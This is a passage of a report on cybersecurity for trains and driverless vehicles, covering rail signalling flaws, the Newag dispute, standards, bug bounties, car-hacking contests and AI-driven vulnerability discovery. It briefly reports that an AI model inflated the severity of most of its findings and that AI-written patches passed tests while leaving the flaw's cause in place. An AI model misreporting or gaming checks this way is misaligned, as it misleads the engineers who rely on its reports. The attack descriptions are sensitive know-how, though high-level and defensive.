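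How the student got the settings is less clear. According to early reports, he intercepted and decoded them himself, but the indictment alleges that the friend gave him the complete set. The friend says he received them from someone online, according to Domino Theory. Crystal Tu, a research fellow at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, told the site that the breach seemed to result more from weak control of devices and poor operational discipline than from a sophisticated attack. If she is right, stronger encryption would have made little difference without more careful handling of keys.

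Tu's colleague Yi-Suo Tzeng warned that a false message could one day carry a "fatal directive". Nothing published about this incident shows that the student could have sent one. His alarm could stop trains, but permission to move comes from the separate signalling system. A false permission would be far more dangerous than a false alarm, so the railway should guard more strongly against it. Taiwan's transport ministry responded to the incident with a one-month audit of railway communications.

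### Commands with no proof of who sent them

In August 2023, false radio commands stopped trains in Poland. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* puts the number at 20 and calls the attack simple, because the trains responded to stop commands on a known, unencrypted radio channel. The system could not check who sent them. Taiwan's railway could at least change its settings after the incident, but Poland had no secret settings to change, so a lasting repair requires a different radio system.

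One argument for letting anyone trigger an emergency stop is that checking the sender can block a genuine alarm. A track worker who sees a broken rail may have only seconds to warn an approaching train, and the check can go wrong, for example because a key has expired. If a network receives 50 genuine alarms a year and the check wrongly rejects one in 1,000, the railway loses a genuine alarm about once in 20 years, and many people could die as a result. As long as nobody sends false alarms, the check has no benefit to offset that risk. After an attack like Poland's, the railway has to weigh the risk of losing a genuine alarm against the disruption and injuries that sudden stops can cause, and the answer is no longer obvious.

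Freight trains in North America have a related weakness, and exploiting it could do more than stop a train. A device on the last wagon reports the state of the rear of the train to the locomotive and can apply the brakes there on command. As on a car's CAN bus, each message carries a checksum but no proof of its sender.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a warning on 10 July 2025. In *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), CISA says that a false command could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. Brake failure is more serious because the train can no longer fall back on its safe state. CISA knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw, which it rated 8.1 out of 10 under one version of CVSS and 7.2 under the next.

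CISA's warning came 13 years after Neil Smith, one of the two researchers it credits, found the flaw. According to Smith's account in SecurityWeek, he and a government security team spent several years trying to persuade the Association of American Railroads, which maintains the technical standard for these devices. The association wanted proof from real trains instead of a laboratory, but such a test could have caused an accident. In 2016 the association publicly disputed an article based on his findings. The other researcher, Eric Reuter, found the flaw independently in 2018 and presented it at a conference. Smith has since learned that someone had reported the flaw to the association as early as 2005. He submitted his findings again in 2024, and this time the association announced that it would act.

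Smith says that an attacker could derail trains and shut down the whole national network from very far away. Chris Butera of CISA replied that an attacker would need access to railway lines, special equipment and deep knowledge of the system, which makes widespread attacks unlikely. Butera is probably right about the network, since a radio signal reaches only the trains within range and halting a continent's freight would take people in many places. His argument is weaker for an attack on a single train, because one person beside the line might be enough and nobody can guard every mile of track.

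The railways have to replace or upgrade about 25,000 devices at the front of trains and 45,000 at the rear, and SecurityWeek reported that this would begin in 2026. Siemens, which makes some of them, plans no software fix for its existing devices because the flaw is in the shared standard. The long-term solution is new equipment that uses a new protocol, and each train needs it at both ends. If the railways replace front and rear devices at the same pace and pair them at random, only a quarter of trains (0.5 × 0.5) will have new devices at both ends when half of each kind are new. The other three-quarters will still depend on the old link.

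### The maker as a suspect

The attackers in the cases so far were outsiders, but a dispute in Poland is about a train's manufacturer. Newag builds the Impuls, an electric passenger train that several Polish regions use. Some of these trains broke down after independent workshops had serviced them. One workshop, SPS, hired the security research group Dragon Sector to find out why. In the announcement of their 2024 talk at the hacker congress 38C3, *We've not been trained for this*, the researchers reported finding code in the trains' software that simulated failures when it detected an attempt at servicing.

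The story became public in December 2023. According to the trade publisher ROLLINGSTOCK Agency, the press investigation reported that trains failed to start after maintenance by third parties or after travelling a million kilometres, and that several failed to start after a particular date in November 2022. A former Polish minister for digital affairs confirmed the findings. The researchers also report, from sessions of a parliamentary working group, that operators had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which took the company ten minutes.

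In a January 2025 paper, Newag calls the accusation an absurdity and a lie. It argues that it had no reason to make its own trains fail, because maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business and its sales of new trains depend on a reputation for reliability.

That argument addresses the manufacturer's motive but doesn't establish what the code does. Five per cent of a company's business can still be worth protecting, although sabotaging its own trains would be a large risk to take for that share. The researchers' client, SPS, also had an interest in the outcome, since it stood to be blamed for the breakdowns. A court could settle the matter by having independent experts examine the software.

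Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, and SPS prepared a counterclaim for an apology and for the trains' downtime, according to Krechetov and Savenkova's (2024) *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* describes two lawsuits, one against the workshop and one against individual researchers. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts* puts the sums at about $1.7 million and $1.36 million, and points to a contradiction in Newag's case, in which the company claims both that the researchers altered its software and that they did not. Neither suit appears to have ended in a verdict, and it is not clear when one will.

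Polish competition and law enforcement authorities also took up the case. In March 2024 the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau began auditing one region's contract for 17 Newag trains, according to its *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*.

If the researchers are right, signed updates and verified start-up would not have helped, because the locks came from the maker. An operator needs other protection against its supplier, such as a contractual right to have outsiders inspect the code, or a clause that makes the supplier pay for unexplained standstills. The operators learned about the code only because a workshop paid for an investigation that was not part of its contract.

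### What changes without a driver

All four cases involved trains with drivers, so they are indirect evidence about driverless lines.

| Case | What carries over to a driverless line | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2026 | A false alarm can halt the service, and settings that never change can leak | The drivers' part, since the alarm would go to control-room staff or straight to the brakes |
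| Poland, 2023 | Any command is open to abuse if the train cannot check its sender | The radio system itself, which a modern metro does not use |
| North American freight | Equipment at both ends of a link has to change before the old link can go | The link itself, since the carriages of a metro train stay coupled and exchange brake commands by cable |
| Newag | Nearly everything, because a software lock works the same with or without a driver | Very little |

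The biggest difference appears after the stop. Suppose that a false alarm halts 30 trains between stations. With drivers on board, all of them can move as soon as the control centre is satisfied that the alarm was false. On a driverless line whose trains need someone to restart them by hand, six staff who take 15 minutes per train would need

30 ÷ 6 × 15 = 75 minutes

to clear the line, and passengers on the last trains would spend all that time with no railway employee on board. Restarting the trains remotely would cut the delay to a few minutes, but it would also give control-room accounts a command that moves trains, and an intruder would find that more useful than one that stops them. The operator therefore has to protect the restart more strictly than the stop, for example by requiring two people to approve it and by leaving automatic train protection in charge of where the train may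 go.

Jorge Aldegunde, head of railway services at the assurance company DNV, expects a successful cyberattack to disrupt a fully driverless line far more severely than one with drivers. In *Sam Sherwood-Hale spoke to Jorge Aldegunde* (Sherwood-Hale, 2026), he says this follows from treating risk as a matter of likelihood and consequence. DNV sells cybersecurity assurance, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the restart calculation also supports it.

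Operators can also choose where trains stop. If an alarm does not concern the track ahead, continuing to the next platform is often better than braking in a tunnel, because passengers can get out at the platform. To make that choice, operators need an alarm that identifies the problem and its location. With Taiwan's general alarm, the control centre had to call the sender to find this out.

### The standards, in order

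Railway engineers have written down how to prove that equipment is safe, and only recently how to prove that it is secure. The European standards came in this order:

| Standard | First published | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50126 | 1999 | Reliability, availability, maintainability and safety over a railway system's whole life |
| EN 50128 | 2001 | Software for control and protection; EN 50716 replaced it in 2023 |
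| EN 50129 | 2003 | Safety evidence for electronic signalling equipment |
| TS 50701 | 2021 | Cybersecurity |
| IEC 63452 | Still in preparation | Cybersecurity, as an international standard |

Under EN 50126, the railway and its suppliers define the system, list what could go wrong, set a maximum rate for each dangerous event, and divide that rate among the system's parts. Four safety integrity levels indicate how strict the resulting limits are. At the highest level, a function such as keeping two trains off the same track may fail dangerously at most once in 100 million hours. If 1,000 units performing that function each run 20 hours a day, they accumulate 7.3 million hours a year, so the limit allows one dangerous failure among them about every 14 years.

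EN 50128 covers software, which does not wear out, so its failure rate cannot be measured in this way. The standard instead prescribes methods, such as independent testing, with more of them at higher safety integrity levels. EN 50129 then requires the supplier to assemble the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that an independent assessor examines.

These levels do not measure how well a system would withstand an attack. A train protection unit that fails by accident only once in 100 million hours may still obey a false command every time. IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, therefore uses a different scale. Its four security levels are defined by the attacker the system should withstand, from someone who causes harm by chance or carelessness up to a skilled group with large resources. No formula converts one scale into the other.

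*Towards the first railway cybersecurity international standard*, by the French trainmaker Alstom, explains why the industry wanted more than the IEC 62443 family of standards. It argues that the family lacks a track record for systems with varied, spread-out parts, such as a railway's trains, trackside cabinets and control rooms. CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, began work on TS 50701 in July 2017 and published it four years later. TS 50701 is a technical specification, which ranks below a full standard. CENELEC offered it to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) as the basis for a worldwide standard.

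The result, IEC 63452, is late. Benoliel (2023), in a presentation at a railway cybersecurity conference in Athens, gave July 2025 as the due date, but the IEC's members were still voting on a draft that October. They approved it for registration as a final draft on 7 November 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue (ISS, *Railway applications*). In Germany the public could comment on the draft until August 2026 (DIN, *Railway applications*, 2026), and the working group was still drafting when Sherwood-Hale interviewed Aldegunde for a September issue. The European edition is planned for 15 February 2027 (iTeh, *Railway applications*, 2025). The standard had therefore almost certainly not been published by the beginning of December 2026.

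According to DIN, the German standards body, its aim is to prevent deliberate attacks from reducing a railway's reliability, availability, maintainability or safety. Because this includes availability, false alarms matter too. Stopping a line in response to a forged message is right for safety, but it still fails to meet the aim because the attack has disrupted service.

The draft runs to 283 pages, and its central procedure resembles the threat analysis that carmakers do. On an invented driverless metro it would go roughly like this:

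1. The team defines the system and its boundaries, here the trains, trackside computers, control centre and radio link.
2. It makes a first estimate of the risk, assuming that an attack succeeds in stopping the line.
3. It divides the system into zones with similar needs for protection, and identifies the conduits, the links between zones. The radio is a conduit between the trackside and the trains, and the passengers' Wi-Fi is a zone of its own.
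4. It compares the first estimate with the risk that the railway tolerates. If the risk is higher, it examines threats and weaknesses in detail. For each it can apply a code of practice, copy the requirements of a comparable system, or calculate the risk explicitly.
5. It writes down the security requirements, and the asset owner, normally the railway, approves them.

In the last step, the customer who will use the equipment has to agree on which risks to accept, whereas a carmaker mostly decides this by itself. The draft also calls for a cybersecurity case alongside the safety case, and for updates to the risk assessment once the railway is running. Like the carmakers' standard, it sets no common limit for tolerable risk, though an annex gives four example methods for deciding what to accept.

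Safety and security requirements can also conflict, so the draft requires that security measures not adversely affect essential functions. This rule is hard to apply, as the check on emergency alarms shows. A strict reading would rule out any check that could ever reject a genuine alarm, and a loose one would allow almost anything. Another annex covers the relationship between safety and security levels, but it is informative, so following it is optional.

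Aldegunde's team has tried the draft on the monorail in Santiago de los Caballeros, in the Dominican Republic, which will run without drivers. Its designers could consider security from the start, whereas most railways have to add it to their existing systems.

### Repairing equipment built to last

Trains and signalling stay in service for 30 years or more, and their designers assumed that only railway staff would have access to the wiring. Even after everyone agrees that a flaw exists, it is slow to fix for several reasons.

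Safety approval delays security fixes for signalling computers. The safety evidence covers a particular version of the software, so changing the software means showing again that it is safe. Suppose the supplier issues a fix every month and an assessment takes four months. The railway cannot assess each fix separately, so it assesses them in batches. A fix then waits two months on average for the next batch and spends four months in assessment, and the flaw may be public during those six months. iTeh's *Railway Infrastructure and Safety Standards* (2026) describes a new edition of a signalling safety standard that covers partial modifications and retrofits and adds basic cybersecurity requirements where they affect safety functions. Clearer rules may shorten the assessment, but the railway will still need one.

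Suppliers can avoid some of this work by keeping security functions separate from safety functions. A separate unit in front of the signalling computer can check who sent each message and pass on only genuine ones. The supplier can then fix a flaw in that unit without changing the signalling software. The assessor still has to confirm that the unit cannot delay or alter messages in a dangerous way, but much less often.

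Felix Wu, an engineering dean at Taiwan's National Cheng Kung University, told Domino Theory that operators of critical infrastructure typically upgrade their control systems only after something fails. He added that outsiders can hardly judge how well prepared operators are, because the information is closely guarded. Managers see no reason to spend money replacing old equipment that still works, and a flaw that nobody has exploited is easy to overlook. The 19-year-old settings in Taiwan suggest that operators also put off repairs that need no new equipment.

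For equipment that cannot be changed soon, the IEC draft's annex on older systems recommends dividing networks into zones, inspecting installations regularly, monitoring traffic and putting security gateways in front of vulnerable parts. These measures suit a cabinet connected to the control centre by cable, because a gateway can be placed between the two. They help much less with a radio receiver that accepts commands from anyone within range. On North American freight trains, the weakness will remain until the railways replace the devices at both ends and stop accepting the old commands.

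## Finding flaws through tests, bug bounties and hacking contests

A threat assessment rests largely on guesses until someone attacks the system with its owner's permission. Companies arrange such attacks in four main ways.

| Method | Who attacks | What it tends to find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The maker's own staff, with the source code and design documents | Errors deep in the software and weak designs | Mistakes that follow from an assumption the whole team shares |
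| Hired testers | A specialist firm, for a few weeks under contract | Routes from one part of the system to another | Whatever the contract leaves out or the firm has no time for |
| Bug bounty | Any outsider who accepts the rules, at any time | Surprises in websites, apps and cars that people own | Equipment that outsiders cannot get hold of |
| Public contest | Teams that prepare for a fixed date | Complete, working attacks on products sold in shops | Every product that is not on the list |

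Hired testers have better access than bounty hunters but much less time. Suppose that a flaw takes 400 hours of searching on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. The chance of finding it within *h* hours is then

1 − (1 − 1/400)ʰ

A tester with 200 hours has a 39% chance of finding the flaw. Fifty bounty hunters who spend 40 hours each, or 2,000 hours in total, have a 99% chance. In practice their chance would be lower, because they would repeat each other's work. They would have no chance if the flaw were in a signalling cabinet that none of them could buy.

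Metro operators therefore depend mainly on their own staff and on hired testers, who can work on a laboratory copy or on the line at night. A robotaxi company is somewhere in between, because outsiders can attack its website and app from home but cannot buy one of its cars.

### Reading the terms of a bounty

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws under agreed rules. Some companies accept reports without paying for them, as Kia America does for its American cars, websites and digital services. Unpaid programmes can still get results. Gizmodo's *General Motors Is Expanding Its Bug Bounty Program* describes a flaw in the Wi-Fi of General Motors cars that the company patched within days of a researcher's report.

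Three companies' published terms differ on nearly every point that matters to a researcher. The Tesla column is based on Tesla's *Product Security* as it stood in August 2026, and the General Motors column on that company's October 2025 terms. Waymo takes part in its parent company's reward programme, and Google lists Waymo's websites and apps among the eligible targets.

| | Tesla | General Motors | Waymo |
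|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | Cars that an approved researcher has registered | GM products in general | None |
| Payment | Yes | None mentioned | Yes, for websites and apps |
| Legal protection | No lawsuit or police report if the researcher keeps to the rules | No civil claims if the researcher keeps to the rules | None offered for work on the cars |
| When the researcher may publish | After a "reasonable time" | After GM confirms the fix | No terms for the cars |

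The first thing to check in a bug bounty is its scope, the list of what researchers may attack. Waymo excludes its vehicles and its driving system, and warns riders that tampering with a car's security controls may lead to legal action. Tesla limits research to the security mechanisms of its entertainment system, its gateway, the control units it develops itself and its energy products. A road sign that misleads the cameras would apparently fall outside Tesla's scope, because it defeats no security mechanism.

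Waymo has good reasons to exclude its cars from outside testing. No outsider owns one, and an experiment on a public street could injure someone. But Waymo could lend researchers a computer removed from a car, or a car to test on a closed track. It has not published a promise to protect passengers who investigate a flaw they happen to find in a robotaxi.

Websites and apps belong in a programme's scope. *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026) describes research which found that more than a third of the software flaws in connected cars come from external apps, websites and cloud services. A programme that covered only those would still miss most of the flaws in the study.

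Researchers need legal protection because two American laws can make their work illegal. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted software, including the software in cars. Tesla and General Motors both treat research that follows their rules as authorised and promise not to sue researchers for breaking these locks. Tesla adds that research on a registered car does not void its warranty, and that it will make reasonable efforts to restore software that a researcher has damaged.

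These promises bind only the company that makes them. Tesla reserves the right to forward a report to another vendor whose product has the flaw, and that vendor has promised the researcher nothing. If someone else takes legal action against a researcher, General Motors offers to confirm, if asked, that the researcher followed its policy. That may help in court, but it cannot prevent the case. The lawsuits over the Newag trains in Poland show that this risk is real.

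Security teams then have to sort, or triage, the reports. General Motors refuses reports taken straight from automated scanners and reports of theoretical damage without evidence. Tesla asks for a working demonstration. These requirements save staff time, but they also discourage people who notice something odd and lack the skill to prove it. Vehicle operators should probably give such people a separate way to report with fewer requirements, since a depot mechanic may see the first sign of an attack.

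Repair times are harder to judge because few companies publish them, and a median can hide long delays. If a company fixes nine flaws in ten days each and leaves the tenth open for three years, its median is ten days. Anyone assessing a programme should also ask for the age of the oldest open flaw.

### How long to keep a flaw secret

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it once the maker has had time to fix it. The prospect of publication puts pressure on the maker to act. Much of the software industry works with a limit of about 90 days. Kia took 64 days to fix a reported flaw, and Subaru took 16 hours.

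Neither Tesla nor General Motors commits to a fixed deadline. Tesla gives researchers seven days to report a flaw that reaches beyond their own registered car, but allows itself a reasonable time. General Motors forbids publication until it has confirmed a completed repair, even if no completion date exists. Researchers who publish a flaw that General Motors never fixes therefore lose the legal protection.

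One argument in General Motors' favor is that a software fix often reveals the flaw, because attackers can compare the old version with the new one. If owners have to install the update themselves or visit a dealer, as with the Jeep recall, publishing on the day of the fix exposes every car that hasn't been updated yet. A sensible compromise would tie publication to the share of vehicles that have the fix, with a deadline after which the researcher may publish anyway. A robotaxi company that updates its whole fleet within days needs very little extra time.

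When several manufacturers buy the same flawed part from one supplier, a researcher who finds the flaw may tell only one of them. Carmakers set up the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Auto-ISAC) in 2015 to pass on such warnings. Members, including suppliers, send in what they have found, and the centre forwards it to the others, anonymously if the sender prefers.

Confidentiality makes members more willing to share warnings, but it keeps outsiders from judging how many circulate or how fast anyone acts on them. A warning is useless to a company that does not know which of its vehicles contain the affected part. A robotaxi company should therefore keep a list of every component and software library in its cars, and occasionally test how long it takes to find one.

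Auto-ISAC also sponsors the CyberAuto Challenge, a yearly event in Michigan, with Ford lending two of its buildings in 2026. Students and mentors there work on complete new cars, which outsiders seldom get to do.

### Pwn2Own Automotive

The largest public contest for car technology is Pwn2Own Automotive, held in Tokyo every January since 2024. It is run by the car-security firm VicOne and the Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend Micro that buys previously unknown flaws from researchers. Contestants register for a target in advance, a random draw sets the order, and each team must make its attack work at the event. The organisers then share the details privately with the makers.

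| Year | Zero-days | Prize money | Money per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 49 | $1,323,750 | $27,000 |
| 2025 | 49 | $886,250 | $18,100 |
| 2026 | 76 | $1,047,000 | $13,800 |

VicOne's *Rev Up for Pwn2Own Automotive 2025* confirms the number of flaws for 2024. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025* gives the 2025 totals, and *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) gives those for the latest edition.

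The payment per flaw halved in two years while the number of flaws found rose by 55%. The contest's rules explain much of both changes, so the trends don't necessarily mean that cars are getting easier to hack.

The number of flaws found at a contest depends on how many teams enter. VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025* reports 50 attempts in 2025, and Childs announced a record 73 entries on the eve of the 2026 contest. The rate barely changed, from 0.98 flaws per attempt to 1.04 per entry. If no team chooses a product, the contest finds no flaws in it, however weak it is.

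The payment depends on the organiser's price list and on luck in the draw. Only the first team to succeed against a target gets the full prize, and a team whose flaw is already known (a "collision") gets less. In the 2026 edition, the average payment per new flaw was about $14,000 on the first day, $15,100 on the second and $9,100 on the third, when seven of the 13 successful demonstrations involved a collision. These averages are calculated using the running totals that Childs published after the second day. Payment also depends on the target, since a single successful attack on a Tesla can pay more than several on car stereos.

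The organisers also paid out only about a third of the 2026 prize pool, which exceeded $3 million according to SecurityWeek's *Over $3 Million in Prizes Offered at Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*. Perhaps the targets with the largest prizes were too hard to hack, or perhaps too few teams thought them worth months of preparation. Only the number of serious failed attempts would help to tell which, but teams that fail while preparing never register, so their attempts aren't counted.

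Collisions can be more informative than totals. If two teams search the same product independently, a rough estimate of all its flaws is

total ≈ (found by team A × found by team B) ÷ found by both

Suppose team A finds six flaws and team B finds five. If three are the same, the estimated total is 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10, of which the teams have found eight. If only one is the same, the estimate is 30, of which they have found ten. The method assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find. Since both teams will find the easy ones, the true total is usually higher. Contest entries are also poor data for this method, because a team stops looking once it has enough flaws for a working attack. A maker can still use the formula by hiring two firms to test the same component separately.

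### What the contest attacks

Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive Returns to Tokyo with Expanded Chargers and More* (2025) lists six categories for the 2026 contest, none of them for driverless systems: Tesla, entertainment units, two classes of charger, a test tool for charging software, and automotive operating systems. On the third day, every successful attack was on an entertainment unit or a charger. For the fast chargers, the rules excluded attacks that take control of outside infrastructure, although the blackout in San Francisco showed how much a driverless fleet depends on infrastructure outside the car.

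The contest target most similar to a robotaxi is the Tesla Model 3/Y, since Tesla uses the Model Y for its driverless service. Contestants attack an equivalent unit on a bench, not a moving car. Trend Micro's *Discovering critical vulnerabilities across connected vehicles, EV chargers, and automotive systems* reports that in 2026 the French team Synacktiv broke into Tesla's entertainment system in the category for attacks through a USB port. The finding is serious for the entertainment system, but a robotaxi assessor can learn little from it about the driving software.

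Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 edition had a category for driverless systems. At the DEF CON hacker conference, the AutoDriving CTF had contestants attack self-driving software in 2021 and 2022, largely in simulation. A contest with a real robotaxi would need a closed track, a willing operator and a rule for deciding when an attack has succeeded. Stage contests already have a clear rule, because an attack succeeds if the contestant's program runs on the target.

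A flaw found at a contest may also go unrepaired. After the 2024 contest, the organisers told Alpine, a maker of car stereos, that one of its units did not properly check a digital signature. An attacker could use the flaw only together with others. Alpine analysed the threat under ISO/SAE 21434, classified the flaw under "Sharing the Risk" and said it would not release a patch. The Zero Day Initiative (2024) recorded this decision in its public warning, 141 days after the flaw was reported to Alpine.

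Companies normally share a risk with a supplier or an insurer, but Alpine appears to have shared this one, if with anyone, with the people who had bought the stereo. Yves Bieri's team attacked a newer Alpine model in 2026 and found that the company had generally not fixed the flaws from earlier contests that let an intruder run programs on its units. Bieri (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Tokyo 2026* that the previous year's attack still worked well enough to get the team started quickly. Four teams broke into that model on the third day alone. The stereo's record is therefore better evidence of how Alpine handles repairs than of how hard flaws are to find, and a buyer choosing components for a robotaxi could learn a good deal from such a record.

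### Objections to bounties

Critics argue that bounties attract people to easy flaws, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose that a hard flaw takes 400 hours to find and pays $10,000, and that there is an even chance of someone else reporting it first. The researcher earns

10,000 × 0.5 ÷ 400 = $12.50 an hour

on average. An easy flaw that takes 20 hours and pays $1,000 earns $25 an hour under the same odds. To offer $100 an hour for the hard flaw, the company would have to pay $80,000. Tesla's top reward is in that range: a third-party directory of bounties gives it as $100,000 in its entry *Tesla*.

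A company can also pay researchers for their time, with a grant they keep even if they find nothing. Removing easy flaws is still worth the money, because those are the ones a thief or prankster could use. But a year without serious bounty reports is weak evidence of security unless the company knows how many capable people looked for flaws and for how long.

Another complaint is that bounty scopes leave out the dangerous parts, and the published terms support this. General Motors excludes attacks that block a service and physical attacks on its property. Tesla forbids anything that compromises a vehicle's safety. These exclusions are reasonable when outsiders work on live systems, since a researcher who halted a robotaxi fleet to prove it was possible would cause the harm that testing is meant to prevent.

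The gap is a fault only if no one else tests those parts. A company can find out by writing, beside each entry in its threat list, the method used to check it. For the hypothetical remote-assistance link, hired testers could try to send false advice on a copy of the system, the company could rehearse an outage to see what happens when the link fails, and an internal review could cover staff who leak pictures. Any threat without a method needs a budget for checking it or a written reason for not doing so.

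Publication can also help attackers, as the effect of a published tool on the rating of the false-advice attack showed. But secrecy did not lead to repair of the brake link on North American freight trains, and if the organisers had kept quiet, Alpine's customers would not know that their stereos will stay unpatched. Publication does much less harm when a fix exists. The flaws that let outsiders unlock and start the connected cars of two major makers had already been patched when Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reported them. Researchers can also describe a flaw publicly without releasing a working tool, as Curry's team did with Kia.

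The hardest flaws to disclose are those that nobody can fix for years. Publishing one warns operators, who can add monitoring or barriers, but it also alerts attackers, who may already know about it. The best compromise seems to be to warn every affected operator privately, then publish a warning with few technical details, though this works only if someone has a complete list of the operators.

### When reports outrun repairs

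All of this was based on the assumption that flaws are scarce and take skilled people months to find. AI models changed that during 2026. Anthropic, an AI company, reports in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding known flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its strongest models to look for flaws in important software.

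Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. By 2 November, Anthropic had recorded 37,966 findings. Its public ledger listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck cited in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026, Infosecurity Magazine). By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

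The true share is probably higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the analysis with Anthropic's own dashboard, which lists 629 flaws as patched, including those whose maintainers never answered the report. That would put the share at about 12%. He also notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products, and that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

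Some of the backlog is new, since nearly two-thirds of the ledger's public entries arrived after 8 September. But even the older ones are being fixed slowly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that fixes rose from 202 to 217 between 8 September and 2 November, while total findings grew by 11,813.

The main bottleneck is human checking. In October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked to receive everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, went through 34 reports and judged that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, with nine still open. Since late October his project has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, in effect ending coordinated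 disclosure for those flaws, because it could no longer handle so many reports in private.

AI can also write patches, but these need checking. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested two leading models of mid-2026 on repairing six serious and complex flaws. The models rarely closed every route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the cause in place. The sample was small and chosen for its difficulty, and newer models may do better. In a braking program, though, a subtle change in behaviour could be worse than the flaw, so the maker would have to repeat its safety tests for an AI's patch as for any other.

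### Vehicles that are slow to patch

Vehicles contain a lot of the software that these models are searching. The Zero Day Initiative notes that many recent cars from Mercedes, Subaru, Mazda and Toyota run Automotive Grade Linux, which is open-source. When its maintainers repair a flaw, attackers can read the repaired code on the first day, but cars receive it only after the supplier has adopted it and the carmaker has tested it.

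How much this matters depends on the delay. Suppose that a flaw known only to its finder has a 2% chance each month of being found by someone hostile. A robotaxi company that installs the fix in half a month runs a 1% risk. A railway that needs six months for its safety assessment runs

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11%

If AI raised the monthly chance to 8%, the robotaxi company's risk would rise to 4% and the railway's to 39%. These percentages are invented, but for any small monthly chance, better tools for attackers add the most risk for whoever takes longest to repair flaws. The evidence on actual attacks is less alarming so far. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them. However, most had been public for only a few months, and cars stay in service far longer.

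*L'IA sait maintenant trouver les failles de votre voiture* (Delorme, 2026) reports that Japan's car manufacturers' association believes the most advanced AI has greatly increased the threat of car hacking. Its members want to lock their code away more tightly, even though a Quebec advisory commission found that locked software already hampers independent garages. Tighter locks would also hamper outside researchers and make a case like Newag's harder to uncover. The Japanese government plans to ask American AI firms for early access to data on the software vulnerabilities they find, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*.

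Early access would help only a company that can act on it, which depends mainly on sorting flaws by how serious they are. Suppose that AI tools find 60 real flaws a month in a robotaxi's software and that the engineers can repair and retest 20. The backlog grows by 40 a month. If only six of the 60 let a stranger reach a car over the network, the engineers can fix those at once and then the 14 next most serious. The rest can wait if they are protected by barriers, such as a gateway that blocks the route to them.

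The plan fails if the severity ratings are inflated. Cornelißen cites an evaluation in which Anthropic's model rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while the maintainers agreed on 51.3%. With the model's ratings, about 55 of the 60 flaws would be at the top of the list, and the engineers would choose among them almost at random. They need their own rule, based on what an intruder could reach in the vehicle and how many vehicles share the flaw.

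A company that owns both its code and its update system has the best chance of fixing the flaws that AI finds. In May Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company in the programme, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. A robotaxi operator could do much the same. It could also run the models on new software before any car receives it, when a repair requires no recall or update to thousands of cars. The operator would also have the source code, which most attackers lack.

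Railways with old signalling have fewer options, because some of the equipment cannot be updated at all and many more reports would not speed up the safety assessor. An AI search may help these railways most by showing which old units share a weakness, so that they know where to put gateways and which cabinets to replace first.

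## Building the case that a system is safe and secure enough

After a company has listed the threats to its vehicles, run its tests and repaired the worst flaws, it still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. No single test can settle this for a driverless vehicle, because nobody can try every street, fault and attacker. The company therefore writes an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. An assurance case that covers only safety is called a safety case.

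Some industries adopted safety cases after disasters. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each platform. Railways, nuclear plants and makers of medical devices use them too.

### A small case

The invented robotaxi company from earlier, whose staff choose among the paths that a stuck car proposes, could start from the top claim that remote assistance poses no unreasonable risk to anyone in or near the company's cars, in this city, with up to 500 cars in service. The claim specifies the city and the number of cars because evidence from another city, or from 50 cars, might not support it. The team then divides the top claim into four sub-claims. The test results are also invented.

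| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Only staff on duty can send advice to a car | Hired testers spent four weeks on a copy of the system and could not send false advice | An employee could sell access to a genuine account |
| A car refuses paths that would cause a collision | On a test track, cars refused 600 dangerous paths out of 600 | The test scenes were clear, but cars ask for help in confusing ones |
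| Cars do not block the streets when the link fails | The company rehearsed an outage with 50 cars | In a real blackout, 500 cars could need help at once |
| The company repairs new weaknesses in time | It fixed all 12 reported flaws within 30 days | Nobody may have reported the flaw that matters |

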